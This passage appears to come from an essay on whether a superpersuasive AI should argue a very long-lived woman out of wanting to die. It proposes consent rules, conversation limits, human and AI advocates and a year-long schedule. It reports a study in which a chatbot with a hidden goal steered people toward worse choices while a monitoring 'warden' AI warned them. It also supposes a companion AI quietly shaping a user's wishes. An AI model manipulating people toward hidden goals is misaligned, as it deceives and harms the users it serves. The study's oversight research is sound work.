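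OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to addressing her question in a September 2025 interview. *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Altman could imagine ChatGPT telling terminally ill, suffering adults that assisted death was "in their option space" where the law allows it. He added that ChatGPT shouldn't be for or against anything. Telling a patient about her legal options when she asks fits that aim. If ChatGPT raised the option unasked, it would do what Velleman warned against and make the patient have to justify staying alive.

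In the same interview, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people who die by suicide each week may have talked to ChatGPT first, and he wondered whether it could have been "more proactive". It would be hard for an AI to try to keep people alive while taking no position on whether they should live. It could step in during a crisis and stay neutral about a settled wish to die, but it would have to tell the two apart from a text conversation, and current models still miss indirect signs of risk.

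### Asking first and accepting a refusal

A superpersuasive AI could win the woman's consent to a conversation by the way it asked, so a human should ask instead. That person should read everyone the same few sentences, which should include how many listeners change their minds. The woman should then have several weeks to answer. These rules protect people who don't want to hear the case for living, but not someone the AI has already prepared to say yes. An AI companion of 40 years could have done that without ever mentioning death.

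She could also refuse persuasion in advance, perhaps at 200, before she had any wish to die. Such a refusal would restrict the AI and leave her free to change her own mind. It is harder to decide how she should cancel it. If she could cancel it by telling the AI, the AI might be able to make her want to. But if she could never cancel it, a choice she made at 200 would keep her from hearing arguments she wanted to hear at 300.

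Under Belgian law, as the Constitutional Court set it out in 2015, an advance request for euthanasia counted only if the patient had made or confirmed it in the five years before she became unable to express her wishes. The woman's refusal could likewise lapse unless she renewed it every five years, and she could cancel it sooner by telling an independent person after two weeks away from the AI.

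Canadian law lets some dying patients agree in writing to an assisted death on a set day, even if they have lost capacity by then. Any word, sound or gesture of refusal on the day cancels the agreement. The woman's consent to hear the AI could work the same way, so that any sign she wanted it to stop would end the conversation.

### Limits on the conversation

Limiting the number of conversations would stop the AI from wearing down a person who wants to die. But an extremely persuasive AI might need only one conversation to change the person's mind, so the rules would also have to limit how long each conversation lasted and how many claims the AI could make. The AI that argued with the person would also have to be separate from any AI that ran their home. Otherwise, it could keep arguing with them during daily routines such as breakfast.

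Requiring true reasons on both sides protects the person from lies and convenient omissions. But an AI biased toward her living is a poor choice to present the case for honoring her wish. Someone who accepts that a life can be complete should write that case, and the person should choose which side to hear first. Somebody still has to decide whether the result is balanced, and people with different views of her wish would probably disagree.

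Requiring the AI to disclose its methods would rule out only those that depend on secrecy, so it could still use others, such as repetition. Disclosure may even help the AI. *Manipulation and the AI Act* cites growing evidence that labeling a system as AI can deepen people's trust in it, and a study in which some users took a chatbot for a human after it had been identified as a machine. If disclosing methods has a similar effect, the woman might relax when she should be most careful. She would be safer if the AI also had to disclose its methods to someone whose job was to examine them.

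### An advocate at her side

Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested whether a second AI could do that job. They had 120 people make four decisions after chatting with an AI: whom to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of them, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund that paid the broker a higher fee. Some participants had a "warden", an AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. The warden could not see the first AI's reasoning or block its messages.

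| | Without a warden | With a warden |
|---|---|---|
| People who did what the AI secretly wanted | 65.4% | 30.4% |
| Simulated users who did so, with a weak warden | 34.7% | 13.5% |
| Simulated users who did so, with a warden as capable as the AI | 34.7% | 10.8% |

The warden reduced the AI's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage points in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the hiring task, the drop was only 19 points, which could be due to chance. The warden in the human study was a weaker model than the AI it monitored, and the simulations suggest that even a much weaker one can help. This is encouraging because advocates may never be able to match a superpersuader.

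A superpersuader would still be far harder for a warden to counter than any of these models. If a warden cut its success in the same proportion as in the human study, its success rate in the earlier example would fall from 97 to about 45 percent among women whom living doesn't suit. The decisions in the experiment also had better and worse answers. The warden could compare two funds by their likely returns, but it would have no similar way to calculate whether living suits the woman.

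Wardens also raise false alarms. When the AI had no hidden goal, people with a warden were 8.6 points less likely to make the choice the task called for. In the investment task, the warden sometimes flagged honest advice to seek the best average return as possible manipulation, and strengthened some people's existing wish to avoid the worst outcome. A warden like that might warn the woman against an accurate description of how good her next century could be.

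The program's warnings also influence people, and participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average. The woman should therefore have a human advocate as well, one whom the company running the AI neither chooses nor pays. Both models in the human study came from Google, which is harmless in an experiment but would be a poor arrangement for her.

### A final date

A final date prevents endless delay, but it protects the woman only if others must respect it. Dutch patients have no right to euthanasia even when they meet every criterion, and Canadian law doesn't compel anyone to help. To respect the date, the AI would have to stop trying to change her mind and not obstruct her. Whether anyone should have to help her is a separate question.

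A date can also put pressure on her to die. After a year of assessments and farewells, she might feel she had to go through with it. Canadian practitioners must give patients a chance to withdraw immediately beforehand, and she should have one too. She should also be able to postpone without starting again, since some Belgian patients found they could go on living once they had permission to die.

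### One year, with dates

Suppose the woman tells the AI on March 1 that she wants to die, and her society has adopted all these safeguards. If she were in an acute crisis, she would get help at once, and the schedule would not begin until the crisis had passed. She isn't, so the year could go as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The AI listens, says once that it hopes she will live, and gives no arguments. It puts her in touch with an independent advocate. |
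| By March 31 | Two independent clinicians assess her capacity and ask about low mood, grief and loneliness. They tell her what treatment and company she could have, starting whenever she likes. |
| April 1 | The advocate reads her the standard offer to hear the AI's case. |
| April 30 | She gives her answer. Silence counts as a refusal. |
| May 1, June 1 and July 1 | If she accepted, she has an hour's conversation on each date, with no more than ten claims for each side. The advocate and a warden follow it, and she can stop at any time. |
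| September 1 and December 1 | The advocate asks her in private what she wants. |
| February 1 | Two different clinicians assess her capacity again. |
| March 1 | If she has capacity and still wants to die, the AI stands aside. She can postpone for up to five years without repeating any step. |

This period is about four times as long as Canada's minimum and 12 times as long as Belgium's, because she has far more to lose than patients there do. There is no persuasion in the last eight months, because the effects of present systems on political opinions mostly fade within five to ten months. If she wanted to live when asked on July 2 and still wanted to in March, the later wish would be better evidence. A superpersuader's effects might last much longer, so testers would have to measure them before anyone relied on those eight months.

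The schedule also applies if she decides to live. She needs nobody's approval, but the advocate visits her a year later. If her wish to die has returned, she waits three months this time, and the AI may not argue with her again unless she asks it to.

### What each position would still reject

People who favor changing her wish would object most to April 30, because if she refuses to hear the AI that day, she may die without knowing about a reason that would have convinced her by her own standards. They would also see nothing special about the final March 1. She would have wanted to die for 11 years by then, but the rule of succession would still give her about a 1 in 13 chance of changing her mind in the next year, far more than they need to justify waiting. Velleman might accept the limits on persuasion but would still think it wrong to help her die for her own benefit.

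Those who would honor the wish would ask why a woman with capacity needs four clinicians and a year's wait when she has already thought about dying for ten years. Szasz would say that the clinicians had become her judges. Even the standard offer might influence her, because hearing that nearly everyone changes their mind could make her doubt herself before she talks to the AI. Those who would honor the wish might accept a shorter schedule for women who decline the conversations, ending after 92 days, on June 1. People who would change the wish could reply that this rewards women for refusing to listen.

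Those who judge the means would object that the schedule starts too late. An AI that has been her companion for 40 years may have shaped what she wants long before the first March 1, when no advocate was present. They would also ask why a superpersuader should hold the three conversations when a friend or a much weaker system could put the same case to her. Her answer would then reveal more about her. But a friend would also fail to convince some women whom living would have suited.
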